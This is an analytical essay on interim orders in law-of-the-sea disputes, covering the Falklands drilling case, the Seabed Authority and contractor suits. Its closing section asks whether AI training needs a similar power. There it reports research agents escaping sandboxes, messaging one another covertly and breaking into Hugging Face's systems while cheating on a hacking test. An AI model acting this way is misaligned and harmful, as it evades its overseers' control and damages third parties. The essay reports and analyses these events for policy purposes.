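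The United Kingdom replied that the dispute was really about who owned the islands. It also warned of "devastating consequences" for the territory's economy, according to the Hindustan Times article *Argentina's bid to block Falklands oil drilling rejected by international court*.

The Tribunal heard the parties on 10 and 11 November and refused the request on 28 November, by 18 votes to 3. E-International Relations' *Will the ITLOS Ruling on the Falklands Have Implications for Chagos?* quotes the conclusion in paragraph 129 that the provisions Argentina relied on "do not appear prima facie to afford a basis" for the future arbitral tribunal's jurisdiction. MercoPress reports that, on the first claim, the judges held that they would have to identify the coastal state with sovereignty over the islands, and could do so only by applying rules outside the Convention. They applied the same reasoning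 to the second and third claims, including the environmental one. The fourth failed because the duty to settle disputes peacefully and in good faith cannot create jurisdiction by itself.

The judges in Hamburg therefore never considered urgency. As Eurasia Review points out, they never ruled that the drilling was harmless or lawful.

Judges Horinouchi of Japan and Patel of India voted against the order, as did Raúl Vinuesa, whom Argentina had appointed for the case. Without the two party-appointed judges, the vote would have been 17 to 2. Eurasia Review presumes that the dissenters were uneasy about letting the state in possession drill while the dispute continues. That worry would be natural, but a judge might also have voted against the order because the environmental claim seemed separable from the rest.

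The Tribunal recorded three British assurances: drilling would not begin before 21 March 2027, extraction would not begin before March 2028, and the United Kingdom would grant no further licences because it had suspended its licensing regime. The last assurance is weaker than the others because it has no date and is based on the suspension. If the suspension ended, the United Kingdom could argue that the assurance had ended too.

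### Why the environmental claim fell with the others

The ruling on the first claim is hard to fault. Under the Convention the coastal state has exclusive rights to the oil in its continental shelf, so a court cannot find that the United Kingdom has taken Argentina's oil without deciding whose coast it is. Argentina's lawyers tried to avoid that question by saying, according to Eurasia Review, that they wanted no ruling on title, only protection for rights that might later turn out to be Argentina's.

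Courts often protect rights on that basis. The special chamber did so for Côte d'Ivoire in 2015, when it barred new drilling on seabed that might have been Ivorian. But that chamber was going to draw the boundary itself. An arbitral tribunal under the Convention cannot award the Falklands to either side, so it will not give a later judgment on title for an interim order to preserve.

That explanation does not work for the third claim. Article 192 imposes the duty to protect the marine environment on "States", not only coastal ones, and Article 194 covers activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". The United Kingdom controls what happens at Sea Lion, whoever has the better title. Judges could examine whether it had properly assessed the risk of a blowout without deciding what happened on the islands in 1833. MercoPress reports that the Tribunal stressed that the Convention applies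 in the disputed waters and that it expected both states to act accordingly.

Argentina's pleading probably explains the result. All four alleged breaches arose from the same act, the unilateral authorisation of the project. To decide whether authorising it without Argentina's agreement was wrong, a court has to know whether that agreement was needed, which depends on title. The environmental measure Argentina requested had the same defect, because a state that asks to carry out its own duty to protect those waters comes close to asking for a share in governing them.

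If that is the right explanation, the order is narrow, and a better-drafted claim could have survived. On a broader reading, no court can hear an environmental claim about waters off disputed land. Those waters would then be the one part of the sea where nobody could enforce the duty to protect it. That reading would also contradict what arbitrators decided in the South China Sea case ten years earlier.

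### Environmental claims in other disputed waters

The Philippines began that case against China in January 2013. Both states claim Scarborough Shoal and many of the Spratly Islands, and China refused to take part. Among other things, the Philippines complained that Chinese fishermen were destroying coral reefs and that China was burying others under artificial islands.

In their October 2015 decision on jurisdiction, the arbitrators said they would treat a claim as one about sovereignty if deciding it required them to rule on sovereignty first, openly or by implication, or if its real purpose was to strengthen the Philippines' position on sovereignty. They found that neither was true. In the award of 12 July 2016, they held that sovereignty was irrelevant to the environmental part of the Convention, because the duties there bind every state in all waters, whether or not the waters are its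 own.

The arbitrators then ruled against China on the facts. Chinese boats had taken endangered sea turtles and giant clams on a large scale, in ways that wrecked the reefs, and the Chinese authorities had known and failed to stop them. China's construction on seven reefs had done severe and lasting damage. The arbitrators could make these findings without deciding who owned any of the reefs.

The Philippines drafted its claims so that the tribunal could decide whether China was harming the reefs without deciding who owned them. It never sought provisional measures, so the award supports jurisdiction over such claims but does not show how a court would handle an interim request. Much of the construction was complete by the time of the award.

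The Chagos arbitration, which ended in March 2015, lies between the two cases. Mauritius argued that the United Kingdom could not create a marine protected area around the Chagos Archipelago because it was not the coastal state there. By three votes to two, the arbitrators declined to decide that claim, since the real dispute was about sovereignty over the islands. But they could decide whether the way the United Kingdom set up the protected area breached the Convention, because that claim depended on promises made to Mauritius in 1965, including promises of fishing rights, and not on sovereignty. They found that the United Kingdom had given those promises too little regard and had breached the Convention.

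Ukraine met the same obstacle after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It began arbitration in September 2016 over fishing, gas, navigation and other matters in the surrounding waters, and also complained about the bridge Russia was building across the Kerch Strait. Russia replied that the case was really about sovereignty over Crimea. In February 2020 the arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction "to the extent that" a ruling on Ukraine's claims would require them to decide, directly or by implication, who was sovereign there. They told Ukraine to file a revised case, and the proceedings continued until a final award on 22 April 2026, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) reports.

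The 2020 formula supports the narrow reading of the Sea Lion order. The words "to the extent that" require a judge to drop the claims that depend on title and keep the rest. The Tribunal also considered Argentina's claims one at a time. The results differ because the Philippines had an environmental claim that did not depend on title, and Argentina apparently had none.

A court can sometimes go further if another body has already answered who holds title. E-International Relations contrasts the Sea Lion order with a 2021 ruling between Mauritius and the Maldives, in which a special chamber of the Tribunal inferred from an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice that Mauritius was sovereign over Chagos. Argentina has no such opinion. The United Nations has encouraged the two governments to negotiate over the Falklands, but it has not decided who owns the islands. Argentina also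 asked the judges to read the Convention together with a resolution on decolonisation from the conference that drafted it. According to Eurasia Review, the judges replied that interpretation cannot create obligations that a treaty does not contain.

### A claim that does not depend on the islands

Argentina has said that it will seek new measures from the arbitrators, who are not bound by the Tribunal's preliminary finding on jurisdiction. It could try to model its environmental claim on the Philippines' claim, for example by alleging that the United Kingdom approved Sea Lion without adequately studying how a spill would affect the surrounding sea. The arbitrators would have to decide whether this was still the same dispute.

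They might also be suspicious of it. The second part of the South China Sea test concerns the purpose of a claim, and President Javier Milei had announced the case in a national address about Argentina's sovereignty over the islands. The Philippines also wanted to win an argument with China, but its environmental claim would have helped it little in a later case about title, whereas Argentina had asked for a role in managing the waters.

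Suppose that Palau brings the case. It has no claim to the Falklands and nothing to gain from a ruling on them, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of using the case to pursue the islands. Both Palau and the United Kingdom are parties to the Convention, so the United Kingdom has already accepted arbitration of disputes about the treaty. Palau argues only that the British authorities are exposing the South Atlantic to a serious risk of pollution. The arbitrators could decide this on the basis of British control over the project.

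Palau would still have trouble getting an interim order from the Tribunal. Eurasia Review expected the arbitrators in Argentina's case to take office in December 2026 or January 2027. On a similar timetable, Palau's arbitrators would be in place at least seven weeks before drilling could start, so the Tribunal could reasonably leave the matter to them. The British assurances played no part in the refusal of Argentina's request, but they would probably determine the outcome of Palau's.

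The United Kingdom would also object that a Pacific island state, thousands of miles away, has suffered no injury and has no right to sue.

### Suing without a special injury

For much of the twentieth century that objection would probably have succeeded. In 1966 the International Court dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia, including apartheid there. The judges split evenly, and the President used his casting vote to decide that the two states had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. The Court said that international law did not recognise lawsuits on the public's behalf.

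Four years later the Court began to change course. In a case about Barcelona Traction, a bankrupt Canadian company with an electricity business in Spain, it distinguished the duties a state owes to another state from those it owes to the international community as a whole. The second kind are called obligations *erga omnes*, and the Court's examples came from the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Obligations *erga omnes partes* are those that a treaty's members owe to one another, and only those members can rely on them.

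In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, adopted its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no injury may complain of a breach if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which it belongs. It can demand that the other state stop the breach and promise not to repeat it. It can also claim reparation, but only on behalf of the injured state or others the duty was meant to benefit.

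The Seabed Disputes Chamber applied this idea to the sea in a February 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. It considered who could claim compensation if mining damaged the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which nobody owns. The Chamber suggested that the Seabed Authority might be able to claim, because it acts on behalf of mankind. It added that each member state "may also be entitled" to claim, because the duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the Area are owed *erga omnes*, citing Article 48.

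This helps the state in the coral bank example, which wanted to protect a high-seas reef that it never used. The remark is cautious, though, and appears in a non-binding opinion. It also concerned compensation after the damage rather than an order to prevent it, but that difference should favour the applicant. Under Article 48, an uninjured state can more easily demand an end to a breach than claim money for it, so a state that might be able to claim money should certainly be able to demand that the breach end.

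The Chamber's statement is less help to Palau, because it covers only the high seas and the Area, and Sea Lion is on a continental shelf. Palau would have to rely on the South China Sea award for the point that the environmental duties are the same in all waters, and then argue that states owe them to the same group everywhere. The International Court strengthened that argument in July 2025, when it held in its advisory opinion on climate change that states' duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions are obligations *erga omnes*. A court could confine that reasoning to emissions, but it is hard to see why states should owe their duties on oil spills at sea to a narrower group than their duties on carbon dioxide that the sea absorbs.

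No state seems to have brought a case under the Convention solely to protect waters in which it had no stake of its own. The nearest example is Australia's 2010 case against Japan in the International Court over whaling in the Southern Ocean, in which Australia relied on the common interest of the members of the whaling convention. Japan did not contest Australia's right to sue. In 2014 the Court rejected Japan's claim that the whaling programme was for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Australia had not asked for provisional measures, and Japan continued whaling while the case was pending.

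### How the International Court protects people who are not parties

The cases that matter most for provisional measures are about genocide. Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In November 2019 The Gambia, a West African state with no special connection to the events, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention and asked for provisional measures. Myanmar objected that Bangladesh was the state specially affected. Bangladesh could not have brought the case, because when it joined the treaty it had refused to accept the Court's jurisdiction without its consent.

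Under Article 41 of its Statute, the Court could protect only the parties' rights. The Rohingya were not a party, but in its order of 23 January 2020 the Court linked their protection to a right held by The Gambia. It reasoned that all members of the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so each owes its duties to all the others, and any of them may sue to end a breach. The Gambia therefore had its own right to seek Myanmar's compliance. The Court found both this right and the Rohingya's right to protection from genocide plausible.

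In assessing irreparable prejudice, the judges considered the danger to the Rohingya still in Myanmar, not any loss to The Gambia. They unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the group, ensure that its forces committed none, preserve evidence, and report regularly until the final decision.

In 2022 the Court confirmed by 15 votes to 1 that The Gambia could sue Myanmar. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented on this point, arguing that a shared interest in compliance with a treaty does not automatically entitle every party to sue over it. A practical concern behind her view is that a government could use such a case to harass a rival. But in Myanmar's case, no affected state could have sued instead. The same will often be true when a state mistreats its own people or damages a part of the sea that belongs to nobody.

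South Africa followed the same route when it sued Israel over the war in Gaza in December 2023. Israel did not challenge South Africa's standing at the interim stage. On 26 January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement to genocide, and to let in humanitarian aid. It did not order the suspension of military operations that South Africa had requested. On 24 May, after the situation had worsened, it ordered Israel by 13 votes to 2 to halt its offensive in Rafah. Some judges read this as a ban on the whole offensive there, others as a ban only on operations that could bring about the destruction of the Palestinian group in Gaza. Israel took the narrower view and continued the offensive.

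The Gaza orders also show how much depends on what has to be plausible. Joan Donoghue, who presided over the Court in January 2024, later told the BBC that it had found that the Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim, but had not found the claim of genocide itself plausible. This test is close to the one NORI defended against the Seabed Authority, and it makes the route much easier for an applicant to use, since few people would deny that a protected group has such a right.

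### What the rights ground cannot do

These cases weaken the argument that a court needs express power to protect a common interest. If a treaty's members owe one another a duty, a judge can treat the common interest as each member's right and protect it under the ordinary rules. On this approach, the Tribunal could have stopped a state from wrecking a high-seas reef even if Article 290 did not mention the marine environment.

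The approach still requires irreparable prejudice. Genocide easily meets that test because a judgment cannot undo the deaths, but environmental damage often does not meet it, even when the damage is serious enough for the environmental ground.

The danger must also relate to the duty the applicant is suing on. South Africa could complain to the Court only about genocide, because that was the only subject on which Israel had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Attacks that broke the laws of war but had no link to genocide were outside the case, however many people they killed. The environmental ground is more flexible if the danger only has to arise from the situation in dispute, as when oil leaks from a detained ship.

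Neither ground provides jurisdiction. The International Court made this clear in 1995, in Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about oil off East Timor. Portugal relied on the right of the East Timorese to self-determination, and the Court agreed that this right was *erga omnes*. But it held that the importance of a duty is separate from a state's consent to be sued, and it could not judge Australia without first judging Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. Argentina similarly lost because the judges would have had to settle a question that the parties had not given them power to decide.

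A state that wants to avoid such cases can therefore withhold its consent. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that no state could bring a case against it before the Court under the Convention without its specific consent, and in 1999 the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's case against it at the interim stage for that reason. The United States has also never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. A state that feared harm to the Pacific could cite the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 remarks, but it could not bring the United States before the Chamber or the Tribunal under the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

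A state can also narrow its consent after a judgment against it. In October 2015, eighteen months after losing the whaling case, Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction.

An uninjured state must also have an existing dispute with the other state before it sues. A neighbour whose beaches are covered in oil will usually have complained, but a distant state may never have raised the matter. In 2016 the International Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom over nuclear disarmament because the Marshall Islands had not made its opposition clear enough to them beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the President's casting vote decided it. For a government that wants to act on behalf of everyone, the first practical step is therefore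 to write to the other state. The Gambia sent Myanmar a formal note a month before it sued, and South Africa sent one to Israel about a week before.

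## Emergency orders by an international authority

Under Article 162(2)(w) of the Convention, the Council of the Seabed Authority may issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment from mineral exploration and mining in the Area, the international seabed. Such an order may suspend or adjust a company's operations. The Council can act without a dispute or an applicant bringing a lawsuit. Its power does not cover harm from other activities, so it cannot stop a trawler or an oil platform.

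The Council has 36 member states. It takes advice from the Legal and Technical Commission (the Commission), a body of experts nominated by states. The Secretary-General runs the Authority's staff in Jamaica.

### From an incident report to an order

Regulation 33 of the Authority's rules on exploring for nodules sets out the procedure:

1. A contractor must promptly report to the Secretary-General any incident in its work that has caused, is causing or threatens serious harm to the marine environment. The Secretary-General must also act if she learns of the incident in some other way.
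2. She notifies the contractor and its sponsoring state, the country that vouches for the contractor and has to supervise it. She also reports immediately to the Commission, the Council and all other members.
3. Until the Council acts, she must take whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable to prevent or contain the harm. These expire after 90 days, or sooner if the Council decides what to do.
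4. The Commission works out from the evidence which measures are necessary and recommends them to the Council, which has to treat the recommendation as a priority.
5. The Council may then issue an emergency order. If the contractor does not promptly comply, the Council must take practical measures itself or arrange for others to do so.

A coastal state that expects mining to damage its own waters can also write to the Secretary-General, who must follow the same procedure if the state has clear grounds. Before testing its collecting equipment, a contractor must guarantee that it has the money and technical means to obey an emergency order.

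The Secretary-General can act on the day she hears of an incident, but if the Council has not reached a decision after 90 days, her measures end even if the danger continues.

The Council may find it hard to agree. Under the 1982 text, a three-quarters majority could issue an emergency order, which expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. A 1994 agreement, which rewrote much of the mining regime to attract industrial countries, removed that rule. The Council now seeks consensus. If that fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one of four groups of members can block it. One group has only four seats, reserved for states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, so three of those states can block an order to stop a mine.

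The Council does not appear to have issued an emergency order. It has had few occasions to, because contractors have only explored for minerals and tested equipment. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that commercial seabed mining has not started anywhere and that no company has applied to the Authority for permission to exploit minerals. In October 2022, during a test for the mining contractor NORI, water carrying sediment and bits of nodule overflowed from the ship into the sea, but no emergency order followed.

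A Secretary-General has used the power to take temporary measures at least once. In November 2023, Greenpeace activists boarded a ship doing research for NORI in the Pacific. Michael Lodge, then Secretary-General, issued temporary measures telling the protesters to stay 500 metres away. He may have had good safety reasons, but this was an odd use of the power, which the regulations provide for incidents caused by a contractor's own activities.

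### Emergency measures for high-seas biodiversity

Article 24 of the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in force since 17 January 2026, provides for emergency measures. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has a seat, adopts them when a natural phenomenon or a human-caused disaster has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious or irreversible harm" to that biodiversity. Any member state or the agreement's scientific body may propose a measure.

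The word "or" makes the threshold wider than the Convention's in one respect, because irreversible harm counts even if it is not otherwise serious. But the clause seems to require a disaster that has already begun, since its stated aim is to keep the harm from getting worse. It would be hard to apply to a planned mine that scientists expect to destroy a habitat. The Conference must also consult other bodies first, and it may act only if neither they nor the rest of the agreement can deal with the harm in time. For damage from seabed mining, the Conference would normally have to leave the matter to the Seabed Authority.

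Emergency measures last for two years at most, and the Conference has to reconsider them at its next meeting. If it cannot reach consensus, it can adopt them by a three-quarters majority, after two-thirds have agreed that further efforts at consensus are pointless. The members can adopt emergency measures between meetings. However, decisions under this part of the agreement take effect only after 120 days, and during that time a member can opt out on certain grounds. Article 24 makes no exception for emergencies. Unless the Conference finds a way to avoid this delay, an oil slick could disperse before the measure against it took effect.

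| Who acts | What has to happen first | How long the measure lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A court under Article 290 | A dispute, a party's request, and a risk of serious harm to the marine environment or of irreparable prejudice to rights | Until the final decision, unless the court changes it |
| The Secretary-General of the Seabed Authority | An incident in a contractor's work that has caused or threatens serious harm | Up to 90 days |
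| The Council of the Seabed Authority | Serious harm, or a threat of it, from seabed mining | No fixed limit |
| The Conference under the biodiversity agreement | A disaster that has caused or is likely to cause serious or irreversible harm | Up to two years |

### Two contractors against the Authority

A regulator with the power to close a mine can abuse its authority, and the Convention lets contractors challenge it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Two contractors did so for the first time in 2026, over an inquiry into whether they had broken their contracts.

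NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, hold exploration contracts from the Authority in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. A third subsidiary, TMC USA, wants to mine there under American law, without the Authority's permission. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the United States changed its rules on 21 January 2026 so that a company could apply for exploration and mining rights together. TMC USA applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, which partly overlaps NORI's and TOML's contract areas.

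The Council had started its inquiry in July 2025. All 21 contractors replied to a first circular that nothing put them at risk of breaching their contracts. The Commission nevertheless singled out two of them, and in March 2026 the Secretary-General sent NORI three more questions:

- Had it done, or did it plan, anything that might help someone appropriate the international seabed outside the Convention?
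- Had it acted, or did it plan to act, inconsistently with its exclusive rights under the contract?
- Had it shared exploration data with outsiders, or would it?

NORI had until 31 May to answer. Instead, on 21 April, it asked what procedure the Commission would follow and what legal basis the questions had. The Commission's chair replied in May that the Commission was not in session and she could not take a position on its behalf. On 5 June both contractors sued. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported that NORI's contract was also up for renewal in July, and that the company wanted to keep the Authority from ending it.

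Both companies relied on the ground of preserving the parties' rights, and nobody in the case alleged imminent harm to the sea. The companies asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and to stop the Authority, which is responsible for preventing damage from mining, from issuing or using any findings until judgment. These companies, which hope to mine the seabed, were the first to invoke the Chamber's power to order interim measures, a power that exists partly to protect the marine environment.

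### The direction of 29 June and the orders of 18 July

On 29 June, the President gave a direction against hindering a later order. In response, the Authority advised the Commission to suspend work on both NORI's extension and the questions that the contractors had asked in April. The direction did not expressly require the Authority to halt either piece of work, but its effect was to delay the answers that the contractors were suing to obtain.

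The Chamber kept the direction in force on 6 July. The next day the Authority announced that the Commission would consider the extension anyway. According to ITLOS, the Authority gave three reasons: NORI wanted the extension, any recommendation could be revisited, and the contract would expire on 22 July if the Commission waited. These were good reasons, but the first two had applied equally a week earlier. NORI accepted the change and withdrew its request for clarification, so the judges did not have to decide whether the Commission had complied with the direction.

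The main legal argument in Hamburg concerned Article 189 of the Convention, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretionary powers. The Authority said that deciding whether to question a contractor, and what to ask, was plainly a matter of discretion, and it warned the judges against "micromanaging" its work. NORI replied that it was challenging only the process, and that the Authority had no discretion to act unfairly.

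The Chamber agreed with NORI on this point. It found provisionally that due process is "extraneous" to the Authority's discretion and that Article 189 did not prevent it from hearing the case. It also found the Authority's assurances too general to remove the risk to NORI's right to due process, partly because NORI's request for clarification was still unanswered.

The measures were mild. The Authority had to follow due process, explain its procedures, clarify its questions and give the contractors a reasonable time to respond. Both sides had to cooperate and report by 31 August on what they had done. Antsygina notes that the Chamber let the inquiry continue and refused to freeze its findings or rule out an adverse effect on NORI's extension.

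The two ITLOS orders also differ slightly. The order on NORI's request requires due process in both the inquiry and the extension procedure, whereas the order on TOML's request covers only the inquiry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), a law firm's note, wrongly attributes the extension measure to both orders, but it correctly says that in practice contractors can now challenge the Authority during an investigation, without waiting for a penalty.

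Hong (2026) reads the orders as preserving the Authority's supervisory role while subjecting it to judicial scrutiny. That seems fair, since the Authority lost an argument about jurisdiction and had to explain itself, but could still investigate and, at the end, punish.

### After the orders

Days later, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council also delayed the rules on commercial mining at its July session. The Authority then said in a statement, reproduced in Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*, that its inquiry "remains in effect".

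NORI therefore kept its contract, but Antsygina notes that the Authority can still suspend or terminate it for serious, persistent and wilful violations. The Chamber has not yet decided the merits. One of its judges, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, wrote in a declaration that at that stage it might consider whether the companies were misusing their separate legal identities to evade the treaty. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American application. Antsygina thinks it was both a genuine defence of the contractors' rights and well-timed leverage. That view fits the Chamber's decision, in which the judges unanimously found merit in part of the request.

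The American process may move faster than the inquiry. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the company said on 9 November it expected a decision on its application by mid-December. TOML's contract with the Authority expires on 11 January 2027, so the Council may have to consider renewing it just after the United States has allowed a sister company to mine part of the same seabed.

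### If a contractor challenged an emergency order

The July orders concerned a slow inquiry with no fixed end date. An emergency order would test the same principles under more pressure. Suppose a machine collecting nodules spreads sediment far more widely than its operator predicted, and the Secretary-General tells the operator to stop. The operator sues and asks the Chamber to lift the halt until judgment.

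The operator could cite the Chamber's view that a hearing after the decision ordinarily comes too late. If this view were applied strictly, the machine would keep running while the lawyers prepared their submissions. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for an exception, and the Chamber should make one that lets the Secretary-General stop the machine first and hear the operator within days. Regulation 33 already requires the Council to consider the contractor's information before it issues a longer order.

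The operator might also argue that the sediment was harmless and that the Authority therefore had no power to act. Article 189 allows claims that the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction, and serious harm, or the threat of it, is a condition of the emergency power. The Authority would answer that judging the harm is part of its discretion. The July orders do not settle this. A workable compromise would be for judges to ask whether the evidence could reasonably support a finding of serious harm, without repeating the scientific assessment.

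In such a case the environmental ground could help the regulator. Any measure under Article 290 must be appropriate, and the Chamber could hardly consider restarting a machine appropriate if that would probably cause the harm the article is meant to prevent.

### Authority or court

The Authority's reputation for speed depends on its Secretary-General, who can act at once. NORI's letter of 21 April, by contrast, had to wait for a Commission meeting that opened on 29 June. The Chamber took 43 days from the request to its order, but its President issued his direction on the same day he received NORI's letter asking for one. Both institutions move faster when one person can act alone than when a group has to meet. The Authority still has an important advantage, because it can act on its own initiative, while judges have to wait for a party to bring a dispute.

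The Authority is also better placed than the Chamber to make scientific judgments. Its Commission includes specialists in fields such as oceanography and mining and sees contractors' reports every year, so it does not have to learn the subject during a two-day hearing. The Chamber can appoint experts, but in the environmental cases so far the judges have relied mostly on what the parties gave them. The weakness in the Authority's knowledge is that much of the data comes from the companies it regulates, and under Regulation 33 it relies first on a contractor to report its own accident.

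The court has the advantage of independence. The Commission both investigates contractors and recommends whether to renew their contracts, and the Chamber quoted an earlier report by a Secretary-General that described an "inherent conflict of interest" in combining approval and enforcement. The Authority replied that bodies in international organisations often have several functions. That is true, but the Authority has a deeper conflict, since the Convention makes it responsible for both organising seabed mining and preventing the resulting damage. A regulator that has spent decades preparing an industry may be reluctant to close its first mine. Judges are also elected by states, but they serve nine-year terms and are not responsible for developing seabed mining.

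It is harder to say whether the Council's political nature is an advantage. Alberts and Alegría report that 46 countries have called for a brake on seabed mining. Those with seats on the Council can argue there about who should bear the cost of a halt, and their decision may have more support than an order from eleven judges. That is an advantage for a long pause affecting a whole industry. In an emergency, the Council's politics are more of a danger, because the investor states that would lose most from an order need only three votes to block it.

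If the Council refused to issue an emergency order, a member state could still go to the Chamber. Article 187 lets it sue the Authority over an omission that breaches the mining rules, but under Article 189 the judges could not issue the refused order themselves. A claim against the contractor's sponsoring state would avoid that obstacle, because the sponsor's duty to supervise the contractor does not depend on the Council's discretion. The Chamber could order the sponsor to stop the work under the environmental ground.

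## Whether AI training threatens a shared interest of the same kind

The Seabed Authority and the courts can halt work at sea because states agreed to that by treaty. No treaty gives any court or agency the same power over the training of AI models. An argument for creating one on the model of Article 290 has three premises:

1. The environmental ground exists because some harm falls on all states, and no litigant's own rights fully capture it.
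2. Some frontier training runs, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, risk harm of that kind.
3. An agreement on AI should therefore contain a common-interest ground, meaning a legal basis for interim orders that protect something everyone shares.

Judges Laing and Wolfrum held views close to the first premise. Many AI researchers and some company heads now believe something like the second, although most write about AI development as a whole rather than particular training runs. The third premise seems to be new. Researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI development, but none of them appears to have used the law of the sea to argue for an interim power of this kind.

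### Dangers before release

Many of the risks people associate with AI arise only once outsiders can use a model. A terrorist cannot get help with a virus from a half-trained model on a company's servers, and an employer cannot replace its clerks with one. A court worried about those risks could let the training finish and bar the release. It would have reason to stop the training itself only if some danger arose before release.

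Language models used to learn mostly by predicting text, so training looked harmless in this respect. Companies now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. If the tasks involve writing and running code, the model acts on real computers throughout its training. Developers confine it to isolated environments called sandboxes, so the risk to outside systems depends largely on whether the model can get out of them.

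In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached systems outside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June for research models that the company never meant to release. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although in many of these experiments they were supposed to do neither. In July, during tests of the models' hacking skills, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to the agents' attempts to cheat on the test by finding the answers. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

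OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Its technical report on the incident dates the first unauthorised exchanges between agents to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff missed or failed to act on several signs. Outsiders have had a limited look at the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

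These events support part of the second premise, because the danger arose without any release. In some ways the model was riskier in the laboratory than in public use. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT service, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, adds that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

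But the incident fell far short of harming everyone. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on the availability of its products. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the agents. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The main victim was an identifiable company that could complain on its own behalf. A comparable case in the law of the sea would be oil washing up on a neighbouring state's beach, which the rights ground covers well enough.

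In another incident in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. That number suggests that the problem extended beyond one week in July, but it is little evidence of how much damage any of the organisations suffered.

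Some of the danger also arises between training and release. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies first use their most advanced systems internally, where outsiders may not see how much of the research the systems are doing. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. If they are right about where the risk comes from, a court that could suspend only training could not address much of it, because a company could obey the order and still use its finished model to design the next one.

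### From one laboratory to everyone

The second premise holds only if something that begins inside one company can harm the whole world. Chan and colleagues give the fullest account of how this might happen. They describe a loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and so produce better systems, which do still more of the research. If the loop is strong enough, it could compress years of progress into months.

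Whether it is strong enough depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better software adds to the automated workforce, but further improvements become harder to find, and *r* measures which effect is larger once AI systems do all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

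Many things could prevent this. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and there is mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would slow the loop. Large training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much these delays would matter.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme scenarios depend on the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. He shows that growth cannot run away to infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of models is twice as capable as the last and takes three months to build, capability grows sixteenfold in a year, which is very fast but never runs away to infinity. If each generation also took half as long as the one before, an endless series of them would fit into six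 months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). Ord's result makes the second case look much less likely, but few institutions could keep up with even the first.

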